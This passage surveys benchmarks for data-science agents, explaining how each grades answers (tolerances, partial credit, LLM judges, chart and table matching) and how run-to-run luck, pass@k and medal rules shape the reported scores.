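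Eight freelance data scientists wrote the requests in the brief style they would use with an assistant. For 422 problems, they described code in existing GitHub notebooks. The three who did this best then wrote the other 660 problems from scratch for datasets that had appeared on Kaggle since February 2022, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the solutions in training.

Brief requests are often vague. In a small sample, Yin and colleagues found that about 45% didn't fully determine the expected output. Some left open which columns a table should have, and others whether to return a list or a table column. An earlier request or its code settled the matter in about 30% of the vague cases. For the rest, the grader has to be forgiving. It treats a list, an array and a one-column table with the same contents as equal. For larger tables, let $v$ be the reference and $\hat{v}$ the program's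 output. The program passes if

$$v_i \in \hat{v} \quad \text{for every column } v_i \text{ of } v$$

so extra columns don't matter. Yin and colleagues reason that a user can easily drop the columns they don't want. They report that the grader wrongly rejects fewer than 10% of correct solutions. The rule is also generous in a way that could hide uncertainty: if the request is for the mean income in each region, a program that returns the region, the mean and the median passes, even if the model included both because it couldn't tell which one the user wanted.

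The best model in the original tests was PaChiNCo, which Yin and colleagues made by training a 62-billion-parameter language model further on Python files and then on 3.8 million notebooks. It solved 78.3% of the problems from existing notebooks and 48.6% of the new ones, with a problem counted as solved if any of 30 attempts was right. The new problems are harder, but the model did worse on them even when the solutions were of similar length, so some of the older code may have been in its training data.

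The more informative experiment varied how much of the notebook the model was given. With only the current request and a description of the original data's columns, PaChiNCo solved 44% of the existing problems and 17% of the new ones, and its mistakes mostly involved variables it had no information about. Adding the two cells before the request, which usually hold the previous request and its solution, raised the scores to 72% and 36%. The gains levelled off after five to seven cells. Removing the column description but keeping the rest of the notebook cut the score on new problems from 48.6% to 37.2%.

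PaChiNCo had to infer the contents of the kernel from text. Agents can now print a table's columns before using them, which should prevent many of the resulting errors. But ARCADE, like the teaching-notebook problems, filled the earlier cells with correct solutions before each new request, so the model's mistakes never carried over into later requests.

### Long analyses that change course

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 68 tasks made from Kaggle notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each and 2,225 in total. The agents work in DSGym, and the kernel keeps running from the first request to the last. On average, a request depends directly on about three earlier ones, the most distant of which is 11 requests back.

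Many of the requests change the terms of the analysis. The table below gives an example of each kind, adapted from the paper, with the average accuracy of the five models tested:

| Kind of request | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New definition | Count users with at least 10 sessions as highly active | 44.4% |
| Update | From now on, require 20 sessions | 32.2% |
| Counterfactual | For this question only, suppose the cutoff were 5 | 28.5% |
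| Rollback | Return to the first definition and recompute | 22.2% |

These can go wrong in a kernel. An agent might keep the highly active users in a variable called `active`. If it answers the counterfactual by overwriting `active` with everyone who had 5 sessions, it will use the wrong group for the next ordinary request. If it overwrites `active` at the update, the original group is no longer stored when the rollback comes, and the agent has to rebuild it from the conversation. As with the incomes, the code can run without an error in both cases.

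Rollbacks may be easier than their accuracies suggest. A rollback can happen only after something has changed, so rollbacks tend to come later in a task, when the models did worse on all kinds of requests. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last.

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 48.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 (43.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.6%), Kimi K2.6 (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (32.0%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged every answer by comparing it with the reference. It agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 450 answers, and its last place suggests that it didn't favour its own answers.

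Some of the failures behind a score of 48.5% come from mistakes the agent made earlier in the task. Xu and colleagues sorted the failures using DSGym's categories of ordinary errors, such as faulty code, and added three categories for long analyses. The largest of these three was the cascade error, in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. Together, the three made up between 52% of failures (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6). Because one early mistake can make many later requests fail, the scoring method accounts for some of the steep decline over a task. That seems fair for a user who needs the final figures, but it makes the score a poor measure of how often the agent goes wrong at any one step.

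The agents also took about four fewer steps per request, on average, as a task went on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents were relying on what was already in memory and checking it less, so early errors persisted. To test whether that memory was harmful, they reran GPT-5.4, clearing the kernel once partway through each task. The agent could still read the whole conversation but had to rebuild any variables it needed.

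Compared with the original run on the same later requests, the reset helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been getting up to 70% right, and hurt considerably where it had been doing better. The reset may have removed bad variables in the first case and good ones in the second, but some of this pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing. Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by their scores in the original run and then measured the change from those same scores. A task that scored low partly through bad luck will tend to improve on any second attempt, and one that scored high partly through good luck will tend to get worse. Comparing the reset run with a second run that kept its memory would separate the effect of the reset from the effect of luck.

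The software around the model also matters here. Xu and colleagues tried Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 12 of the tasks. Codex running GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 65.6%, while GPT-5.4 in the standard DSGym setup scored 57.0% on the same tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to tell how large the difference is, but better software around the model may recover some of the lost accuracy without a new model.

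### Working through a desktop

In all these benchmarks, the harness passes code straight to Python. A person doing the same work has to open a program, find the right file, type in the right window and notice when something has gone wrong. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to do these steps too. Its 275 tasks run on an Ubuntu desktop with Jupyter, the code editor VS Code and a web browser, and the agent works by moving the mouse and typing. One task is to calculate an efficiency ratio for mobile phones from battery power, talk time and weight, save a bar chart of the group averages, and name the group with the highest average.

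After each action, the agent receives a new screenshot. In one of the two settings, it also receives the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, text boxes and other elements on the screen. It can take at most 15 actions. A script then checks the files the agent produced, for example to confirm that a correlation is within 0.01 of the expected value. The agent passes if it scores at least 95% on the task. About a tenth of the tasks also use an LLM judge, mainly to assess charts.

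Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 56.7% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 50.6% with screenshots alone. GPT-5 was next, at 29.8% with the tree, and no open model passed more than about 1%. Three people with data-science training averaged 85.1%.

Rahman and colleagues say that agents did consistently better in Jupyter than in VS Code, mainly because they had less trouble with terminals and setup. Their own results don't support this:

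| Model | VS Code, screenshots only | Jupyter, screenshots only | VS Code, with tree | Jupyter, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0% | 35.7% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 17.3% | 27.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.2% | 11.0% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.3% | 2.4% | 17.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 39.2% | 23.9% | 27.5% |

With screenshots alone, seven of the nine closed models tested did better in VS Code than in Jupyter. With the accessibility tree, six of the nine did better in Jupyter, though the strongest model did about equally well in both. Notebooks may be hard to operate by sight because they have many small cells and buttons, and the tree may make up for this. The comparison can't show whether this explanation is right, because the Jupyter and VS Code tasks are different. Jupyter also has only about 52 tasks, so a single task moves the score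 by two percentage points.

These scores combine skill at analysis with skill at using a computer, in proportions that vary between models. Rahman and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand and attributed 97–98% of the open models' failures to misreading or mishandling the screen. Such a model might analyse the data well if it could open the file. The stronger closed models failed more often on terminal commands, code and reasoning. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 50 increased GPT-4o's pass rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%. When it was given screenshots alone, telling it to use the command line wherever possible raised its score from 19.3% to 20.7%.

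## Checking the answer to a multi-step analysis

A longer analysis can end in a number, a phrase, a table, a chart, a file of predictions or a program. In each case, the grader has to ignore harmless differences from the reference answer and catch the ones that matter. Six benchmarks make this distinction in different ways.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DA-Code*, built tasks from analysis projects on Kaggle, GitHub and other sites. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ScienceAgentBench*, adapted theirs from code published with scientific papers. DSBench, as *DeepAnalyze* (2025) describes it, draws on Kaggle and on ModelOff, a financial-modelling contest. The questions in *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) come from analysts' work at Adyen, a payments company. For *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to find the relevant files in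 a large collection before it can start. The newest of the six, *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), includes business data from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The averages per task in this table are from Sun and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Data | How it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA-Code | 500 | Public projects, 23 MB per task | Exact match for tables and charts, partial credit for predictions |
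| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 44 papers in four fields, 54 MB per task | Runs the program, then applies a criterion written for that task |
| DSBench | 540 | Contest problems, 11 MB per task | LLM judge for at least some tasks |
| DABStep | 450 | Seven shared files, including 138,000 payments | Near-exact match with one short answer |
| KramaBench | 104 | About 1,700 files in six subjects, 16 MB per task | A rule for each type of answer, some with partial credit |
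| AgenticDataBench | 344 | 15 business and public domains, 493 MB per task | Separate rules for tables, predictions, named fields, charts and text |

### Choosing a tolerance

Suppose the task is to find the share of a shop's customers who bought something again within a year. The reference answer is 0.4237, and the grader accepts an answer $a$ if it is within 1%:

$$\frac{|a - 0.4237|}{0.4237} \le 0.01$$

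Three agents submit answers. Two use the right method, but one rounds the result and the other writes it as a percentage. The third takes an unweighted average of twelve monthly shares, although some months had far more customers than others.

| Answer | Method | Relative error | Tolerance of 1% | Tolerance of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Right, rounded | 0.87% | pass | fail |
| 42.37 | Right, as a percentage | 9,900% | fail | fail |
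| 0.4251 | Wrong | 0.33% | pass | fail |

The stricter tolerance rejects the wrong method's result, 0.4251, but also rejects the rounded answer, 0.42. No tolerance in between would accept only the rounded answer, because 0.4251 is closer to the reference than 0.42 is.

Specifying the answer format in the question works better than changing the tolerance. If the task says "give a proportion to four decimal places", agents with the right method should all write 0.4237, and the grader can be strict. DABStep attaches a format instruction to every question for this reason. A KramaBench question about the total amount lost to fraud in the United States in 2024 ends with an instruction to give an integer in millions of dollars.

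Egg and colleagues found that agents often broke such instructions by writing a sentence instead of a number, rounding incorrectly or separating a list with the wrong character. A strict tolerance also rejects some defensible analyses. "Within a year" could mean 365 days or twelve calendar months, and moving a few customers across that boundary might change the third decimal place. If the shop had about the same number of customers every month, the wrong method would give almost exactly the right number, and no tolerance would catch it.

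### Short answers in DABStep

Every DABStep question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a list. The grader compares it with the agent's answer in four steps:

1. It converts both answers to lower case and trims spaces from the ends.
2. If both are numbers, it removes currency signs and thousands separators and accepts a small difference.
3. If both are lists, it splits and sorts them. They must have the same length, and each pair of items must pass this same test.
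4. Otherwise, it removes punctuation and extra spaces. The answer passes if the two texts are then identical or more than 95% similar, letter by letter.

"$42.00" matches "42", and "uber, spotify, nike" matches "Nike, Uber, Spotify". The similarity allowance is for typing errors, but it rarely helps with short answers, because one wrong letter in an answer of 20 letters or fewer lowers the similarity to 95% or below.

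The size of the "small difference" is less clear. The paper's text suggests 0.0001 and its pseudocode has 0.01, and neither specifies whether this is an absolute difference or a fraction of the reference. In the shop example, 0.42 and 0.4251 would both pass with 0.01 and both fail with 0.0001. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 would also match a fraud rate of 0.4% to one of 1.2%, if the answers were written as 0.004 and 0.012. A relative tolerance of 1% avoids that but would match fee numbers 704 and 709, which are different fees in the DABStep data, so rates and identifiers need different rules.

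To test the grader, Egg and colleagues had two people mark 75 answers from several models. The two agreed on 97.3% of the answers and resolved their disagreements on the rest. The grader's decisions matched their final marks on all 75, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, or 18 of the 450 questions.

In DABStep, an answer that is a list gets full marks or none. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to list the fees that applied to a shop on 10 January 2023. It read the manual, looked up the shop's business category and account type, matched these against about 1,000 fee rules, and returned 32 fee numbers in the right format. But some fees also depend on the shop's monthly fraud rate and sales volume. The model never calculated these, so its list included some fees that didn't apply as well as the right ones, and the answer got no marks.

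The total score is also coarser than 450 questions would suggest. The 72 easy questions are all different, but the 378 hard ones are variations on 23 core questions that change the month or shop, for example. An agent that works out how to answer one core question can gain about 16 correct answers, or 4% of the hard set. The variations do make lucky guesses less valuable, which was part of their purpose.

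### Partial credit in KramaBench

KramaBench scores lists using F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of submitted items that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of right items that the agent found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If 24 of the 32 fees had been right and none were missing, $P$ would be 0.75, $R$ would be 1, and the list would score 0.86 instead of 0. Which score is fairer depends on how the list is used. A person checking the fees by hand could easily strike out the eight extra ones, but a program that used the list to bill the shop would charge it the wrong amount.

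For numbers, KramaBench has an exact rule for some questions and a graded one for others. The graded score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{RAE}}$$

where RAE is the relative absolute error, the distance from the reference as a fraction of the reference. In the shop example, 0.42 would score 0.991, the wrong method 0.997, and 42.37 only 0.01.

This formula penalizes answers that are too high much more than answers that are too low. An answer ten times too large scores 0.10, while one ten times too small scores 0.53. An agent that answered 0 would score 0.50, because its error would be 100% of the reference value. Since wrong answers can receive partial credit, a KramaBench score of 55% doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were right.

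### Tables and charts in DA-Code

Most DA-Code tasks end with the agent saving a file. If the file contains a table, the grader extracts the columns the task specified and compares them with the same columns in the reference. An exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. As in ARCADE, extra columns don't affect the score. For text answers, a script first sorts the content into named fields, which the grader then compares in the same way.

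An answer with correct numbers can still fail if they are in the wrong column. One task is to count the pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that two programmers made each year from 2011 to 2016, and fill in a template with one column for each person. GPT-4 counted them and merged the counts with the template's empty columns. The merge produced two columns per person, one full of zeros and one with the counts, and neither had the required name. GPT-4 printed the file, identified the extra columns and wrote code to rename them. If it had submitted the file one step earlier, it would have scored 0.

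Exact matching can also reject correct answers when a method uses random numbers. A task about rainfall in Sheffield requires the agent to draw 10,000 random resamples of the yearly totals and calculate the variance of each. The task fixes the seed, the number that determines the random sequence, at 42. But NumPy has an older and a newer random generator, which produce different sequences from the same seed. Two correct programs can therefore save different tables, and a strict comparison accepts only the one that uses the same generator as the reference. DS-1000 avoided this problem by comparing distributions. AgenticDataBench allows a tolerance in numerical columns, so it would accept small differences caused by randomness or rounding.

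Some DA-Code questions hardly seem suited to exact matching at all. One asks what strategies would help electric-vehicle charging stations cope with heavy use at popular places and times. Sensible answers could differ a great deal. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating judges of agents' work, uses only 50 DA-Code tasks, from the two groups that looked most reliable on manual inspection. (The charging-station question belongs to one of those groups.)

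For a chart, the harness adds a script to the agent's plotting code and runs both to extract the plotted numbers and settings such as the title, colours and axis labels. The grader compares the numbers and any settings that the task specified. One example task is to draw a bar chart of cats and dogs in several groups, with blue and orange bars and a particular title, legend and set of labels. The grader checks all of these but not the figure size, which the task did not specify. Again, one mismatch gives a score of 0.

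If the task doesn't specify the order or scale of the data, the grader sorts or rescales the numbers before comparing them. A chart in percentages can then match a reference in proportions, so the mistake that got 42.37 marked wrong would not be penalized here. But sorting discards the link between each bar and its label, so a chart with the right heights over the wrong groups could also pass. The grader also reads only the chart's data, not the image, so it can't detect overlapping labels or a legend that hides half the bars.

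### Predictions and programs

For prediction tasks, DA-Code places the agent's result $s$ on a scale between a crude method and a very good one:

$$\text{Score} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_{\text{crude}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{crude}}}\right)\right)$$

When the task is to predict a number, the crude method predicts the average for every case, and the best result comes from the top existing solutions. If the crude method has a typical error of 10, the best solution 4 and the agent 7, the agent scores 0.5 because its error is halfway between the other two. For competition tasks, a score of 0 is set at the 80th-percentile result among entrants, so a model can make useful predictions and still score 0.

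The grading rule affects comparisons between kinds of task. GPT-4 scored 48.4% on DA-Code's machine-learning tasks and 24.6% on its exploratory analyses. Huang and colleagues suggest that models had seen less exploratory analysis in training. That may be true, but the grading rule probably explains part of the gap, since it gives partial credit for a mediocre predictive model but none for a mostly correct table.

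ScienceAgentBench uses a fixed pass mark. One task is to build a model that predicts drugs' toxicity and approval status, and the model passes if its ROC-AUC is at least 0.77. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The pass mark gives a clear verdict, but a model that scores 0.76 fails and one that scores 0.78 passes, even though a different sample of test drugs might have reversed their order.

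The agent in ScienceAgentBench submits a Python program, not just its output. The harness identifies the libraries the program uses, installs them in a prepared environment, runs the program and checks the result. This guarantees that the submitted code produces the graded answer, but a sound program can fail if one of its libraries won't install.

Chen and colleagues wrote a separate success criterion for each task. For a search for existing drugs that might treat COVID, the program's top five drugs must match the five in the reference answer. For a sleep study, the sleep onset time, wake time and total sleep time must be "close" to the reference, according to a standard Python function. By default, that function allows a difference of one part in a billion, so an answer rounded to the nearest minute would fail against an unrounded reference unless someone changed the setting.

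The benchmark also measures how closely the program's text resembles the reference program, but any program that meets the success criterion gets full marks for resemblance. A program can do every step of the analysis correctly and still fail because it saved the result in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote rubrics that give points for loading the data, processing it, modelling or plotting, and formatting and saving the output, and had people grade programs by hand with them.

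### When a language model compares the answers

Fixed rules work poorly when a right answer can be worded in many ways or a good chart can have many layouts, so some benchmarks use an LLM judge to decide whether the agent's answer is equivalent to the reference. This is a narrower task than judging whether the method was sound, because the judge has a stored answer to compare against.

KramaBench uses a judge for phrases that don't have to match exactly. Lai and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 84% of answers. The judge for LongDS-Bench reached 93% agreement, though on different answers. Agreement rates can also make a judge look better than it is. If 80% of the answers in a sample were wrong, a judge that rejected everything would agree with people 80% of the time. It would be better to report separately how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects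 right ones.

For charts and maps, ScienceAgentBench shows GPT-4o the agent's figure and the reference figure and asks for a score. In one task, the agent has to map the areas that Toronto's fire stations cover and show the gaps, and the map needs a score of at least 60 to pass. The final score is the average of three responses, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for figures that look like the reference. Chen and colleagues support the method by citing earlier research in which GPT-4o's chart scores correlated reasonably well with people's, which is weaker evidence than a test on their own tasks.

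Egg and colleagues list DSBench among the benchmarks with LLM-judged tasks. They avoided LLM judges in DABStep because of their cost and possible bias, so DABStep leaves out questions that call for a report or a recommendation.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores on the older benchmarks have risen a good deal. The most recent results for three of them come from *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harness called RADAR. RADAR checks an agent's operations against the data. For example, it rejects a filter for "United States" if it has seen every value in the column and the only countries are "USA" and "Canada".

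| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | RADAR, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DA-Code | 30.5% (GPT-4) | 52.9% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| DABStep, hard questions | 14.6% (o4-mini) | 47.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| KramaBench | 55.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73.8% (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

Neither of the models in the last column was the strongest available, so better systems can probably exceed these scores. KramaBench may not be able to measure much of that improvement, because nine data-science practitioners averaged 76.8% on the same tasks, only three points above RADAR. It would be useful to know how much of the quarter they missed was due to human mistakes and how much to unclear questions or wrong reference answers. The current version of DABStep is also close to being replaced. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has closed its list of validated results ahead of a second version.

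The harness accounts for a large part of these scores. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 22.1% on KramaBench with DS-Guru, the simple harness that came with the benchmark, and 73.8% with RADAR. Even so, many of RADAR's failures were plausible wrong answers with no sign of an error.

Sun and colleagues found a similar dependence when they paired three models with four harnesses on AgenticDataBench. The best combination, Kimi-K2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 48.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.7% in Smolagents, a general-purpose harness, but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. Smolagents did best on the marketing tasks, many of which involve files of a gigabyte or more. Smolagents keeps loaded data in memory between steps, as a notebook does, while the other harnesses often reloaded the file and ran out of time.

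The best result in the original ScienceAgentBench paper was 42.2%, from OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. That result is too old to show what current models can do.

Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer benchmark led by researchers at Stanford, is much harder. Its first release has 70 workflows that scientists contributed from their own research, including statistical inference, image reconstruction and sensor calibration, along with a few that aren't data analysis, such as proving theorems. As in ScienceAgentBench, each task has its own tests, which check the files, code or other products that the agent leaves behind. Each model attempted every task three times. In August 2026, these were the shares of attempts that succeeded:

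| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 8.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 7.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 3.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna came last here, although it came close to the human average on KramaBench with RADAR. The difference is due partly to the harness and partly to how reviewers selected the tasks. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers accepted only 70, rejecting those that leading systems could already solve easily. This selection lowered the scores, so they don't indicate how often an agent would succeed at typical laboratory work. The ranking is more informative than the scores themselves, though second and third place are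 only two successful attempts apart out of 210.

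## Turning runs into a score

A grader produces a result for one run of one task, and a benchmark combines hundreds of these results into a score. The rule for combining them matters because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Depending on the rule, the score can measure whether an agent solves a task at least once, how often it solves it, or whether it solves it every time.

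### One success, or success every time

The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has made $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an agent answers a question ten times and is right three times. Its attempts form 45 pairs, of which 21 contain two failures, 21 contain one success and 3 contain two successes. So pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53, but the chance that both of two attempts succeed is only 3/45, or 0.07. That stricter measure is called pass^k, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends reporting it beside pass@k. The two move in opposite directions as $k$ grows:

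| Attempts ($k$) | At least one right (pass@k) | All right (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0 |

A programmer with good tests can run the agent five times and keep a program that passes, so pass@5 describes what the programmer will get. Someone who asks for a shop's repeat-purchase rate usually has no such check. If they can't tell which answers are right, their chance of picking a right one is 0.30 however many times the agent runs. For them, the relevant score is pass@1 for a single answer, or pass^k if a series of answers must all be right. Comparing answers from two runs helps a little, since a disagreement is a warning, but both runs can make the same mistake.

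An average over tasks can hide how consistent an agent is. One agent might solve half the tasks every time, and another might solve every task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass^2 is 50% for the first and 25% for the second.

Scores with different values of $k$ aren't comparable. JuPyT5's 77.5% on teaching-notebook problems was a pass@100 figure. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found in *MLE-bench* that GPT-4o with six attempts at each task (17.0%) matched the stronger o1-preview with one (16.9%). In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs beat the average of four in all 76 configurations tested. The best run always beats the average unless all the runs score the same, but the size of the gap is informative, and for one agent it was 19.4 percentage points.

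### How much of a score is chance

Even without repeated attempts, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to include. For a pass/fail benchmark with 104 tasks, the size of KramaBench, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{104}} \approx 0.094$$

or about 9 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and DABStep's 378 hard questions are variations on 23 core ones. A 60% score on them would have a margin of about 5 points if every variation were a separate test, but about 20 if all the variations on a core question succeeded or failed together.

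Repeating the runs removes only part of this error. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task $i$, and it attempts each of $m$ tasks $r$ times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{r}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and the second from random variation between runs of the same task. Running each task five times would cut the margin from 9 points to 4 for an agent with a 60% chance on every task, but would not change the margin if the agent always solved the same 60% of tasks.

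*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much luck affects agents' results in practice. The agents had to find and run published scientific models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA folds. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. Including follow-up experiments, the study produced 18,240 trajectories.

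Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. These figures cover three of the tasks and include only runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. Among all completed runs on those tasks, differences between repeated runs explained 60.6% of the variance. Whether a run finished was also partly luck. Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished on some runs and ran out of time on others.

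The share due to configurations, here 0.46, is also the reliability $\rho_1$ of a single run. Averaging $n$ runs raises it to

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

With five runs this gives 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8, which is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five.

The 54% figure depends on which configurations were compared. These ranged from no hints to a full recipe for the task, so the real differences between them were large. Among similar agents near the top of a leaderboard, luck would probably account for a larger share. But the figure describes scores on single tasks, and over a whole benchmark, good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. For six of them, between 2 and 7 tasks flipped in each direction, but the total number solved changed by only 1 to 3.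 The seventh solved 17 tasks in the first run and 25 in the second.

A leaderboard based on one run can separate an agent that solves 70% of tasks from one that solves 40%, but the order of agents a few points apart might change if the organisers repeated the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36.

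Cost is the main obstacle to repeating runs. According to Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on nine benchmarks with one run per configuration. Five runs would have cost about $200,000. Ndzomga proposes using only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts solved, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. The money saved could pay for repeat runs. Even when the new agents used an unfamiliar harness, the best shortened benchmarks ranked about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full ones, though they predicted scores much less well. Most of the reversed pairs probably had similar scores, and a single full run can't rank such pairs reliably either.

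### Medals on MLE-bench

MLE-bench, like DSGym's prediction tasks, compares agents with human entrants in past Kaggle competitions. In each of its 75 competitions, the agent trains a model and submits a file of predictions. The grader scores the file with the competition's own metric and finds where that score would have placed on the private leaderboard, Kaggle's final ranking on data whose scores entrants couldn't see during the competition. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside part of the public training data as a new test set. This makes the comparison with human entrants approximate.

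The placing then earns a medal under Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Lowest place for gold | Lowest place for silver | Lowest place for bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Best 10% | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 100–249 | 10th | Best 20% | Best 40% |
| 250–999 | 10th, plus 0.2% of the number of teams | 50th | 100th |
| 1,000 or more | 10th, plus 0.2% of the number of teams | Best 5% | Best 10% |

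The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. As on DSGym, submitting a valid file is much easier than winning a medal. In 2024, o1-preview submitted a valid file in 82.8% of attempts and won a medal in 16.9%.

Scores have since risen to between 70% and 80%, but the highest ones count different things. On the official results page, OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, the top entry is a system called Disarray, from February 2026, which OpenAI marks as using leaked test labels. The best unmarked entries there scored 61.3%. Newer results come from *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, and from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*:

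| System | Any medal | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | Average of three runs |
| Pro² Agent, 24 hours | 70.7% | One run |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | One run |
| Pro² Agent, 48 hours | 76.0% | One run |
| Disarray | 77.8% | Average of repeated runs, with leaked labels |
| Praxist | 80.0% | Best of many graded attempts at each task |

Praxist's score of 80.0% uses the attempt with the highest official grade in each competition, among those that passed an integrity check. A Kaggle entrant can't choose a submission that way, because the private scores appear only at the end. The score is therefore closer to a pass@k figure, the result a user would get with a perfect way to check attempts. Pro² Agent's 76.0% is the highest result that doesn't depend on leaked labels or on choosing attempts by official grade, but it took twice the standard 24 hours.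 Within 24 hours, Pro² Agent matched the earlier record set by AIBuildAI-2.

With an extra day, Pro² Agent won 57 medals instead of 53. Even if it gained four medals and lost none, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. OpenAI advises at least three runs, and more runs would be needed to show that the extra time helped.

In 54 competitions (72.0%), at least one of ScienceFlow's three runs won a medal. If its 70.2% average comes from the same runs, all three won medals in at least 50 of those competitions. By contrast, o1-preview's medal rate in 2024 doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Stronger agents may be more consistent, which would fit Wiedmann and colleagues' finding that configurations with higher scores varied less.

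Medals discard a lot of information. In a competition on diagnosing eye disease from photographs, an agent called MARS spent several hours at a score of 0.9194, just below the silver threshold of 0.9196. Tasks with small leaderboards can also account for most of the golds. *MLE-World* (2026) tested several ways of choosing what an agent should try next on 17 MLE-bench tasks. One task, whose leaderboard had only 50 teams, supplied 17 of the 31 golds, and 12 tasks supplied none. One method's gold rate was 9.8 percentage points higher than another's, but the average share of human entrants it beat was 4.4 points lower.

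### Whether pass/fail scoring causes saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that scoring causes much of this problem, which is usually blamed on tasks becoming too easy and addressed by writing harder ones. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks, most of them about software or optimisation, and found two separate faults in pass/fail scores.

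A pass or fail carries too little information to separate similar agents. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Grading errors were larger than these gaps, since stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions.

A pass/fail score also gives no credit for beating the reference. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with ALE-Bench, which has 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. Its official score divides the top ten models into three statistically distinguishable tiers. When they instead gave a pass for matching the median human, all ten models fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that human.

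Their proposed score keeps a pass/fail check for validity, $G$, and multiplies it by a graded measure of quality:

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

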